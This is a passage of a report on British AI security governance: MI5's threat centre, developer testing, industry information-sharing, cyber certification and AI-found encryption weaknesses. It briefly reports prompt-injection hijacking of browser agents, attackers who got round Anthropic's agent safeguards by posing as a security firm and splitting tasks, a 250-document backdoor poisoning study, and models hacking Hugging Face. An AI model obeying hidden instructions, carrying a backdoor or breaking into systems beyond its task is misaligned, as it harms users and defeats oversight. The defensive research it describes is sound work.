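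The government, not the centre, will decide how to respond to each threat, according to UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*. If AITAC concluded that a freely downloadable model could help someone grow a dangerous virus, ministers would still have to decide whether the benefits of restricting such models outweighed the harm to honest researchers, and whether a British restriction would achieve anything. Intelligence officers have no special authority on either question. Separating the roles also protects the assessment, because an analyst who had to pay for the response would be tempted to play down the threat.

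In an article for the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, McCallum wrote that company boards, rather than the government's emergency committee, would make many of the most critical decisions, according to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на МИ5*. A ranking of threats will not help those boards if only ministers and officials can read it.

### McCallum's own ranking

Among misuses of AI, McCallum gave "greatest weight" to biological weapons, above cyber attacks, tailored propaganda and other misuses that had already begun. According to LBC, he reasoned that terrorists have wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons since at least the September 11 attacks but have found them hard to get. If the guardrails on AI models fail, he argued, people with little skill could obtain knowledge they now lack. He was also concerned that AI might generate new pathogens.

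This ranking covered only misuses. McCallum treated AI that could out-think people as a separate and "genuinely novel" problem, and did not say whether it mattered more or less than bioweapons. He appealed to his experience rather than offering a method that outsiders could check. According to Rediff, he said that 30 years of assessing threats had made him "not easy to alarm".

Filippa Lentzos, an expert on science and international security at King's College London, was more immediately concerned about states and well-resourced groups. AI "amplifies expertise that is already there", she told The Guardian, as quoted by Constantin. Anyone making a weapon also needs practical skill, materials, equipment and a way to deliver it. The scientists Anthropic reported fit this view better than the image of an amateur with a chatbot. A trial in which AI models from mid-2025 gave laboratory novices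 no significant help also fits it, but newer models are much stronger, so the trial is weak evidence about amateurs in 2027.

Both McCallum and Lentzos take biological weapons seriously, but their views imply different defences. If amateurs are the main danger, better safeguards on public chatbots and checks on DNA orders could help a lot. A state weapons programme can run its own models without safeguards and make its own DNA, so defending against it depends more on espionage, inspections and preparations such as vaccines. An assessment that ranked "AI and bioweapons" first without specifying who might use the weapons would be of little help in deciding which defences to fund.

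Other experts would add online radicalisation to the list. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), the extremism specialist Farah Pandith approves of AITAC but argues that McCallum understated how far algorithms, along with other features of social media, draw young people into extremism. Her example of cheap AI propaganda is a synthetic newsreader in combat dress, created by Islamic State supporters after the 2024 attack on a Russian concert venue. Online radicalisation is far more common than a biological attack, though any one case is much less deadly. Responsibility for it is also harder to assign, because MI5 investigates extremists but does not regulate social media.

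Ministers' spending did not simply follow McCallum's order. The October 2026 package gave less money to the AI Biosecurity Lab than to cyber security, which got £154 million, based on figures from Infosecurity Magazine. That total covers the centre for software weaknesses, Cyber Shield's first phase and public-sector defences. Another £40 million will pay for a National Agentic Security Unit to monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI agents. Spending less on the threat given the greatest weight is not inconsistent, because cyber attacks happen every day and officials know fairly well what reduces them. But the government has not said whether AITAC's assessments influenced the split.

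### The terrorism centre that came before it

AITAC is the third centre of its kind at MI5, after those for terrorism and for threats from foreign states. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) has the longest public record. It opened in June 2003, eight months after bombers killed 202 people in Bali. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the agencies, had found that MI5 made a "serious misjudgement" by not raising its assessment of the threat in Indonesia before the attack. MI5 then did much of this assessment itself, and JTAC was meant to involve everyone else who had relevant information.

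Analysts at the UK's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) come from 16 government departments and agencies, including the police. They keep access to their home organisations' information and must agree on a common text. JTAC's head answers to the head of MI5, but JTAC sets the national threat level from international terrorism independently of ministers. It considers the available intelligence, what terrorists can do, what they intend to do and how soon, then sets the level at low, moderate, substantial, severe or critical. In April 2026 the level rose to "severe", which means an attack within six months is highly likely, according to NDTV's *Iran, Russia, AI, Terrorists*.

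The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) is the clearest British example of a security body setting priorities for others without commanding them. When it raises the national terrorism threat level, thousands of organisations can change what they do. Police forces move patrols and stadiums search more bags, without needing to see the secret reports behind the decision.

The Intelligence and Security Committee concluded in 2004 that JTAC had significantly improved the agencies' ability to warn of attacks. But on 26 May 2005 JTAC lowered the threat level from "severe general" to "substantial", because it knew of no group with both the intention and the ability to attack Britain at the time. Six weeks later, four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London.

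The committee's report of May 2006 found the lowering reasonable, given what the analysts knew, and thought it unlikely to have affected the chances of preventing the attack. Early in 2005 the Joint Intelligence Committee, the body of senior officials that agrees assessments for ministers, had also judged that suicide attacks would not become the norm in Europe. Parliament's committee was more worried about this judgement, which it feared had made the authorities less alert to the kind of attack that came. It also found that officials across counter-terrorism had not fully understood how British citizens were being drawn into terrorism at home. Bringing more organisations into JTAC had not corrected the mistake, because most of them were making it too.

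The threat level was secret in 2005. The committee asked for more openness, and the government has published the level since August 2006. Publishing the level made it more useful, but it is still imprecise. It stood at "severe" from August 2014 until the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017. That warning was correct for almost three years, but it gave the arena's managers no information about the particular night of the attack.

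JTAC's method will only partly work for AI. An analyst can assess what a terrorist group intends and whether it has the means, but an AI agent that breaks into a website during a test may have no human enemy behind it. McCallum acknowledged this in 2025, saying that AI might never "mean" harm and could still cause it. For such cases AITAC will need evidence about how models behave, which AISI is better placed to supply than informants are. A group's abilities also tend to grow over months or years, whereas the release of one new model can change every group's abilities within a day.

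### When everyone shares the same mistake

Suppose three departments each misjudge one new threat in five, and their mistakes are independent. All three will misjudge the same threat in only 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so at least one of them will nearly always be prepared. Now suppose all three rely on a joint centre that pools their information and misjudges one threat in ten. The centre makes half as many mistakes as any one department, but all three departments will be unprepared in 10% of cases.

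Real departments read many of the same reports, so their mistakes are never fully independent and the true difference is smaller. The value of independent views also depends on what the assessment is for, and AITAC has to serve two purposes. Several independent views are valuable when one worried department is enough to raise the alarm, as in the best-shot case, but a clear common message is worth more when every hospital and water company has to install the same fix.

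Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Joint Intelligence Committee agreed that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons, and the whole British government worked from that mistaken view. The Chilcot inquiry concluded in 2016 that neither the committee nor policy officials had ever examined the possibility that he had none.

Secrecy made the mistake harder to correct. Brian Jones, who led the Defence Intelligence Staff's specialists on these weapons, thought the government's public dossier of September 2002 overstated the evidence on chemical weapons. His superiors had been told that a new secret report settled the question, but Jones's team was not allowed to see it, even though its members had high security clearances and were the people best able to spot the weakness. MI6 withdrew the report the following summer because its source was unreliable.

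Outsiders have even less chance of challenging an assessment. In 2025 MI5 had to apologise for giving courts false evidence about what it had told the BBC about an informant. The BBC could prove the evidence was false because it had a recording of a phone call. An AI company or university will usually have no such proof that one of AITAC's secret assessments is wrong, and may not know that the assessment exists.

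### Safeguards, and what remains unpublished

Lord Butler, who reviewed the Iraq intelligence in 2004, wanted ministers to see the limits of the evidence along with the conclusions. The government later appointed a professional head of intelligence analysis, whose office is responsible for the probability yardstick. Butler also recommended that the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee be someone "demonstrably beyond influence", and so probably in their last job before retirement. The same reasoning applies to AITAC, because its parent, MI5, competes for money to fight the threats that AITAC assesses. AISI and the NCSC also have budgets to defend.

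American intelligence estimates record disagreements. In October 2002 the State Department's analysts objected in writing to the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They were right, but the objection did not change the policy. A recorded dissent helps only if the reader takes it seriously. Recording one is easy, though, and the practice would suit AITAC well because AISI's specialists and MI5's officers are likely to disagree at times about what a model's test score means.

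Publishing threat assessments also lets outsiders find mistakes, and the UK government has done it before. In May 2025 the minister Pat McFadden told a conference that the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment of AI's effect on cyber attacks, Tech Monitor reported. The NCSC had published a similar assessment in January 2024, when it judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years. That forecast is hard to check because the agency's count of nationally significant incidents has since both risen and fallen, and it doesn't show how many attacks involved AI. Published forecasts would be easier to judge if they included the measure to judge them by.

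Judgements about which AI threats matter most also need frequent revision. In November 2026 the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, stressed that AI had not created new ways to attack, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. By early December the agency had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two messages are compatible, because old methods can become much more effective. But a company that had planned its spending around Horne's November remarks would have had to reconsider within weeks.

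The government has published little about how AITAC will work. It has not given the centre's budget, staff numbers or the name of its head. It has not said whether AITAC will set a public threat level as JTAC does, whether companies will see its assessments, or how it will record disagreement. The division of work between AITAC and the NCSC is also unclear, since the NCSC's analysts already call themselves "the authoritative voice on the cyber threat to the UK". If the two bodies judge an AI-driven hacking threat differently, someone will have to decide which view to treat as authoritative.

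For now, ministers get more than one opinion. AISI sent its letter to Burnham about six weeks after McCallum announced the centre, and whether AITAC agreed with the letter is not public.

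## What do AI companies and other businesses contribute?

Much of the evidence that AITAC and AISI assess comes from AI companies, because developers can see requests to their models that police officers and spies would not. Developers also decide which models outsiders may test and what happens to the faults those testers find. Other businesses contribute mainly by securing the networks they own.

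### What AI developers do

Developers let government testers use some models before release. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the American testing centre this access, and Microsoft signed a similar agreement with AISI, according to Fox Business's *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Developers often give the American centre versions with weakened or missing safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with the centre, which had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. That figure doesn't show how long the testers had, or whether any developer changed a release as a result.

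Testing is only useful if the developer fixes the flaws that testers find. In July 2025 the American centre found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could have controlled the computer it was using and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI said in September that it had fixed both flaws within one business day. AISI had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to changes in its software and automated filters. Safeguards are harder to fix than ordinary software, because a filter trained to recognise one way round it may still miss a similar one.

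Developers also look for criminals and spies among their own customers. Software scans conversations for signs of misuse, and investigators examine the accounts it flags. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent to attack about 30 organisations, including banks and government agencies. The company later linked the group to the Chinese state. The attackers had told the agent they worked for a security firm, and had split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and said a few of the break-ins succeeded. Over ten days the company closed accounts, warned victims and informed the authorities.

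Anthropic could see the whole campaign, whereas each target could see only the attack on itself. But Anthropic noticed the campaign only after the attacks had begun. Security researchers complained that its public report left out technical details that other defenders could have searched for, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers.

AI companies now routinely publish reports on the misuse of their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists at least seven that OpenAI published between February 2024 and June 2025. These reports cover only the misuse that a company noticed and chose to publish. Developers also can't monitor models that people have downloaded to their own computers, and most Chinese developers release their models for download.

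### Sharing between rivals

A hacker who loses an account with one developer can open one with another the same day. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023, partly so that developers could exchange warnings. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to do so. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six participants: the four founders, Amazon and Meta. They share three kinds of information:

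- weaknesses in models, such as ways round their safeguards
- attempts to break into models or manipulate them
- abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop weapons

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The narrow scope makes it easier for competitors to trust one another, but it leaves gaps. For example, a fraudster might get a model to write convincing emails without tricking it or revealing any dangerous new ability, and that case wouldn't clearly fit any of the three categories. xAI and the Chinese developers did not take part.

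In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information about security flaws and collections of methods for getting round safeguards, and had used it to improve their models. It gave no figures for warnings, closed accounts or prevented attacks, so outsiders cannot judge whether the Forum's scheme works. The American scheme for sharing cyber indicators did publish figures, and although they were embarrassing, an inspector could see from them that the scheme was failing.

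The clearest public example of AI developers sharing information with each other also protects their profits. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using the Forum to detect customers who collect a model's answers in bulk and train a cheaper imitation on them. This copying is a security concern because the imitation may lack the original's safeguards, but American officials also estimated that it cost US developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The companies therefore have an obvious reason to cooperate against it, and a threat that mainly harms other people would test the scheme harder.

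In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments, though its members can brief officials separately. It wants to keep voluntary sharing apart from any legal duty to report serious incidents, arguing that companies will share fewer warnings if they expect a warning to start an investigation. The argument suits its members but is reasonable, and the American law on cyber information sharing is based on the same idea. The Forum also wants the companies that would have to report to help define a reportable incident. Their engineers know which failures matter, but the companies would also influence which of their own failures officials hear about.

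### The businesses that own the targets

According to ITPro, 88% of the incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's 2026 review began in one of four ways. Attackers tricked staff with fake messages, misused real accounts, or exploited flaws in public-facing software or remote access services. Most businesses can reduce these risks without knowing about frontier AI.

Cyber Essentials, which the government introduced in 2014, sets a minimum standard for cyber security. To get the certificate, a company must have firewalls, safe settings, prompt security updates, controls on who can use which account, and protection against malicious software. The company answers a questionnaire, which an outside assessor checks, and must renew the certificate every year. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds a hands-on technical test.

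Muncaster (2026), in *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low*, reports that a record 61,430 Cyber Essentials certificates were issued in a year, 20% more than the year before. Britain has about 1.4 million businesses with employees, so at most about 4% of them could have been certified that year. The true share is lower, because some organisations hold both levels of certificate and some holders are not businesses. At 20% growth a year, the annual number of certificates would take about 13 years to equal half the number of those businesses.

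In November 2026 the government set up a £2.4 million fund to give smaller firms 75% off a new certificate, techUK reported. If the average certificate costs £400, the fund will cover the discount on 8,000 of them. That is a cheap way to reach firms like the payroll company in the earlier example, which endangers others but gains little from its own spending. But 8,000 is a tiny share of the firms that have no certificate.

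The UK government is using the Cyber Resilience Pledge to recruit large companies to put pressure on small ones. According to the government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge*, the scheme formalises requests that ministers sent to leading companies in October 2025, and it was officially launched at Downing Street on 7 July 2026. Signatories promise to follow a government code on cyber governance and to train every board member within three months. They have one month to join Early Warning and two months to register for a tool that shows which of their suppliers have Cyber Essentials certification.

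Ministers had described the pledge as a promise to require Cyber Essentials throughout the supply chain, but the full terms are weaker and let signatories take a "risk-based approach". A supermarket could therefore require a certificate from the firm that runs its tills but not from the one that prints its posters. That is sensible if the supermarket judges the risks well, but a signature doesn't show how many suppliers will have to improve. In its *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge Information Pack* (2026), the UK Government asks for a public update each year and puts the average cost of a significant attack on a business at almost £195,000.

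More than 60 organisations had signed the pledge by its launch, including Marks & Spencer, Nationwide and Vodafone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories*. govukdiff (2026), a website that tracks changes to government pages, recorded ten more names on 10 July and another 25 on 20 July, bringing the total to nearly 100. Judging by their names, most of these 35 sell IT or cyber security services. They probably had good defences already, and may have signed partly to attract customers. But the 25 also included Tesco, whose demands on suppliers could affect more firms than those of all the small consultancies combined. The number of suppliers that gained a certificate because of the pledge would be a better measure of its effect than the number of signatories.

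According to Rowe, in *Minister’s cyber speech*, Iain Slater of the security company Barrier Networks expects the pledge to work commercially because suppliers without a certificate could lose contracts. David Shepherd of Ivanti, which also sells security products, is less sure that promises lead to action. In Ivanti's research, 81% of organisations had a written framework for defining cyber risk, but only 45% followed it in daily work.

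In January 2025, the government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. Unlike the pledge and Cyber Essentials, it deals specifically with AI. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal, and apply to businesses that use AI as well as those that build it. Under the code, for example, a company whose email agent can read customer records should assess in advance what would happen if a stranger's message hijacked the agent. It should also limit what the agent can access, keep a person responsible for it, and monitor it for odd behaviour. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification three months later.

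The code has no public list of signatories and, unlike Cyber Essentials, offers no certificate, so nobody has a reliable count of the firms that follow it. This matters more as businesses give AI agents access to their systems, because a company can pass Cyber Essentials and still run an agent that follows hidden instructions.

Businesses have also started to help one another. In November 2026 BT announced a training scheme for small firms, with support from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others, according to ITPro's *BT teams up with tech industry big hitters*. BT promised more than 100,000 hours of training by the end of 2028, an average of about four minutes for each British business with employees.

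### The invitation to build a national defence

In his CYBERUK speech in April 2026, Jarvis invited AI companies to develop a national cyber defence with the government, including systems that could autonomously find and fix weaknesses in critical networks. He argued that the state could not protect those networks simply by buying ready-made products, and promised a formal agenda "in due course", Rowe reported.

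The first results came from inside government. In June the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* described trials of frontier models in the government's own cyber defence. The trials were led by a centre that the NCSC ran with DSIT. By October two pilots had helped to find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026).

The larger project is Cyber Shield, which the NCSC and DSIT announced in early July. Some of its agents would search for weaknesses as an attacker might, while others would watch for intruders. Each organisation would control its own agents, but the agents could warn one another. If one spotted an intruder at a power company, for instance, agents at other power companies could start looking for it within seconds. The NCSC also wants to scan important British internet addresses automatically and block known malicious sites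 across the country.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the NCSC admitted to "significant delivery challenges" and said it could succeed only with help from frontier AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The NCSC plans to start with government networks and critical infrastructure. AI agents that can change settings on a hospital's network could also cause an outage there, so the hospital will need good reasons to trust them.

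The companies' most visible contribution so far has been access to their models, either for government teams or as credits for the planned biosecurity lab. This access is useful, but it makes the companies more like suppliers than the partners in joint development that Jarvis described. It also leaves the defences dependent on models that a foreign government can cut off, as happened with Mythos. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, quotes a minister saying that Britain cannot afford "to rely entirely on technology built overseas".

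### The encryption disclosure of December 2026

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Many methods rely on calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse without the key. In the second half of 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the methods that protect the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies announced this in a joint statement on 5 December, after governments had issued warnings.

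Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses they had found in cryptography before making them public. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) quotes the companies as saying they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. It urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards because those use different mathematics.

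Britain's NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was "new" and "valid". Whitehouse would not identify the methods affected, and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. Two days later, the companies disclosed who had made it.

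But they still didn't name the methods. They also didn't disclose how or exactly when they had found the weaknesses, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*. So it isn't publicly known how long Britain had to wait.

The usual practice in software security is to tell the owner of a faulty program privately and publish the details once a fix exists. But a widely used encryption method may have no single owner, and replacing it everywhere takes years. Naming a flawed method would show hostile states where to look in the meantime. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) did describe attacks on two methods in detail, but neither attack affected any system in use.

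Because of the secrecy, independent mathematicians can't check how serious the weaknesses are, and a hospital that uses several encryption methods can't tell which to replace first. The secrecy does less harm than it would for most flaws, since the advice is to move to post-quantum methods whichever older ones are affected.

It is more troubling that one government knew first. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks into foreign ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that other countries don't know about. There is no public evidence that it did so here, and its warning helped everyone. Still, the NCSC heard about the weakness through an intelligence alliance rather than directly from the two companies, even though both work with AISI. Countries without such an alliance may have had only the public warning.

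Khaleej Times carried a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. In their joint statement, the companies appeared to confirm that they were continuing and argued that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is probably true, but stronger models could also produce discoveries that the companies fail to keep secret.

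Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended. The NCSC kept its deadline of 1 January 2031 for the highest-priority work. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reported that the full migration should be complete by 2035. Whitehouse called this timetable sufficient but encouraged organisations to move faster if they could. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reported that the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, called it "too long".

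The two timetables differ partly for practical reasons. An AI company with modern systems can change its encryption much faster than a water company with 20-year-old equipment, and post-quantum methods already protect about 70% of British internet traffic. But the companies that know most about the weaknesses are moving years ahead of the official deadline, which is some reason to think the deadline is too relaxed. Whitehouse insisted that the dates "aren't optional", yet the NCSC itself cannot fine a company that misses them.

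### When a company supplies the evidence about itself

In each of these activities, the public must rely heavily on what companies choose to reveal. A developer decides which cases of misuse to publish, and usually knows more about its model than any tester does. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' hack of Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI deserves credit for the admission, but much of the evidence about the failure came from OpenAI itself.

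The next day OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories build the models that make such attacks easier, and many sell defences against them. The warning may be entirely right, and later British assessments largely agree with it, but officials should still want evidence from people with no commercial interest in the matter.

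Money can distort a company's evidence in either direction. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, they had to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. When OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability, it was both warning about safety and telling investors how powerful its product was.

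The government has mixed motives too. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered the use of AI in public services and closer sharing of technical information with AISI. Such agreements are not binding and commit no money by themselves, but they can lead to contracts. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that it would help build an AI assistant for the government's website. Jarvis also celebrated OpenAI's and Anthropic's expansion in Britain in the speech that invited AI companies into national defence. Ministers who want a company's investment have another reason not to embarrass it.

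A government customer can also press a company to weaken its safeguards. The US defence department signed a deal worth up to $200 million with Anthropic in 2025. In March 2026 it labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic kept its limits and went to court, but a company with less money might have given in.

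Companies can argue that they have strong reasons to be honest. A developer that hides a serious flaw risks losing customers and facing lawsuits when someone else finds it. Companies also sometimes publish results that hurt them. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with safety goals than its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. A rival has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. But two companies that test each other regularly may become less critical of each other, and neither can force the other to share its newest model.

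Governments that exclude everyone with industry ties will have trouble finding testers who understand frontier models. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up Anthropic shares and moved across the country to run the American testing centre, then lost the job within four days. White House officials had worried about Burns's links to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Requiring testers to sell their shares, as AISI's chair did, removes the most direct financial conflict without losing their expertise.

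Independent audits are the remedy with the widest support. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI accepted such audits in September 2026 as part of a four-point agreement with the White House. The agreement keeps the American system of self-regulation. The audits' reliability will depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling mortgage investments paid credit-rating agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave their top grade to many investments that later collapsed.

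A body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could have the same weakness. The three companies want to set safety standards without government oversight, starting by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They could agree on standards faster than a legislature and with more technical knowledge, but they would be setting the rules for their own behaviour.

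Britain could reduce its own conflict of interest without new powers over developers. It could keep the officials who negotiate contracts away from AISI's testing, and publish every commercial agreement with a company whose models AISI examines. AISI could also state when a developer has refused access or failed to fix a serious weakness, without describing the weakness. Developers might respond by giving AISI less access.

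## What do universities and independent researchers contribute?

Universities and independent research groups have more freedom to contradict AISI and AI developers, because developers have products to sell and AISI depends on developers for access and on ministers for money. They check what companies and officials claim, and study problems that would earn a company little or take an agency too long. They also train many of the specialists that companies and agencies later hire.

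### Research with no obvious buyer

Researchers who reviewed AI security research for DSIT listed the disposal of old models among its neglected topics, according to Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research*. A company earns money by launching an AI system but very little by retiring one safely. If a hospital stops using a diagnostic model and leaves a copy on an old server, a thief might be able to recover patients' details from it. The researchers also wanted more work on how outside suppliers develop and train models, and on users who rely on false answers.

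DSIT wanted that review, so the government would pay for some work of this kind. Universities add people who can spend years on one question and publish the answer even if it is unwelcome.

AISI pays for some of this research through the Alignment Project. Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what people intend. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) announced the first 60 projects and said new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. Developers study alignment too, but they have little commercial reason to pay for evidence that their own methods will fail on stronger models, a possibility AISI's directors raised in their November letter to the prime minister.

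Other questions need an agency, a company and a university to work together. In October 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic, Oxford researchers and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI and data science, released a joint study of data poisoning. AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* calls it the largest so far. An attacker poisons a model by putting documents online and waiting for a developer to collect them as training data. The documents can plant a "backdoor", a phrase that makes the model misbehave when someone uses it.

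*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that as few as 250 malicious documents were enough to poison both a small model and one trained on over 20 times as much data. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, in which case the second model would have needed over 20 times as many malicious documents. Frontier models are far bigger than either, so the number may not hold for them. Still, a few people could write 250 documents in a month, and developers can no longer assume that the volume of their training data protects them.

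The Turing also runs a defence and national security programme in close collaboration with the government. It houses CETaS, the policy centre that produced the 2023 resilience report and has since studied AI-enabled crime.

### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO cyber defence conference on 25 November 2024. According to LASR (2024), it received £8.2 million from the Integrated Security Fund, a government budget for national security work. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* lists the partners as the Foreign Office, DSIT, GCHQ, the NCSC, Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the Turing and Plexal, a London innovation company. The trade report *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* adds Dstl and AISI, and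 remarks that AISI seemed to do much of the same work as LASR.

They overlap, but LASR concentrates on protecting AI systems from attackers. Plexal defines AI security here as defending models and the systems around them against adversaries. That covers the firm whose email agent obeys a stranger's hidden instructions, but not an agent that breaks into a website with no attacker involved. LASR's broader mission does, however, mention risks "from" AI as well as to it.

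Each LASR partner has a different role. Five Oxford science departments took on the first ten doctoral students, and the university's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) studies how well countries are prepared and AI supply chains (the outside models, data and software that go into an AI product). The Belfast team works with companies on AI-based security technology. The Turing does research for LASR's national security objectives and brings in other universities, and Plexal recruits businesses, according to LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*.

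Oxford described the government money as "catalytic", because officials expected industry to add more. Cisco, the American networking company, was the first technology company to join LASR, according to its *Strengthening AI Security*. It works with GCHQ and the NCSC on research and demonstrations in north-west England. Cisco and the government also sponsor a programme for small British firms with products that protect AI supply chains, according to Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups*. An earlier scheme, LASR Validate, gave small firms six weeks to test their products with industry. In early 2026 LASR advertised further opportunities in AI agents, infrastructure and supply chains.

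LASR's clearest published result is a checklist for governments, *The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026), which Oxford's GCSCC released in March after two years of work, consultations with more than 200 experts and trials in three countries. Its 59 indicators, in ten areas, include whether police and courts have the skills to deal with AI-enabled crime, whether employers know about AI tools that staff use without permission, and whether a country has given clear roles to the bodies responsible for AI and cyber security. Britain would have trouble answering the last of these after the reorganisation of July 2026.

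The first trial took place in Mongolia in February 2025, with British and Japanese funding. GCSCC's *Reviewing the Impacts of National AI Readiness Assessments* describes testimonials the researchers collected over the next 12 months. Mongolian officials and businesses said the exercise had made AI a higher priority and moved discussion on to practical matters, such as the risk of relying on foreign services. The government was also writing a national AI strategy. This is weak evidence that the checklist caused these changes, because the centre was gathering testimonials about its own work and many governments were writing AI strategies anyway.

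There are fewer visible results on the technical side. In May 2026 LASR's home page listed no research papers, and its notices for doctoral places still contained placeholder text. Researchers may have published in journals without LASR's name on the work, and some results may be secret because GCHQ is a partner. LASR's small budget also limits what to expect from it. In October 2026 ministers added £120 million to AISI's funding, almost 15 times LASR's initial grant.

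### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

In November 2026, independent researchers had about two weeks to judge whether an AI company had undermined the encryption that governments were telling everyone to adopt. Unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack lattice problems, which concern grids of points in many dimensions. Two American post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for setting up shared secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on these problems being hard to solve.

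Anthropic sent its findings to several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that other specialists learned of the findings after a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that month, and that many of the attendees formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Its 21 members published their assessment on 30 November, the day Anthropic released four papers.

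The members compared how much computation the new attack and the best existing attacks would need at the key sizes people use. They had to do this because a method can be faster in theory but useless in practice. Suppose an old method takes 2ⁿ steps to solve a problem of size *n*, and a new one takes a billion times *n*³ steps. At size 20, the old method needs about a million steps and the new one 8 trillion. At size 60, the old method needs about a billion billion steps, over 5,000 times as many as the new one. A mathematician would rightly call the new method faster, but it poses no added threat to keys of size 20.

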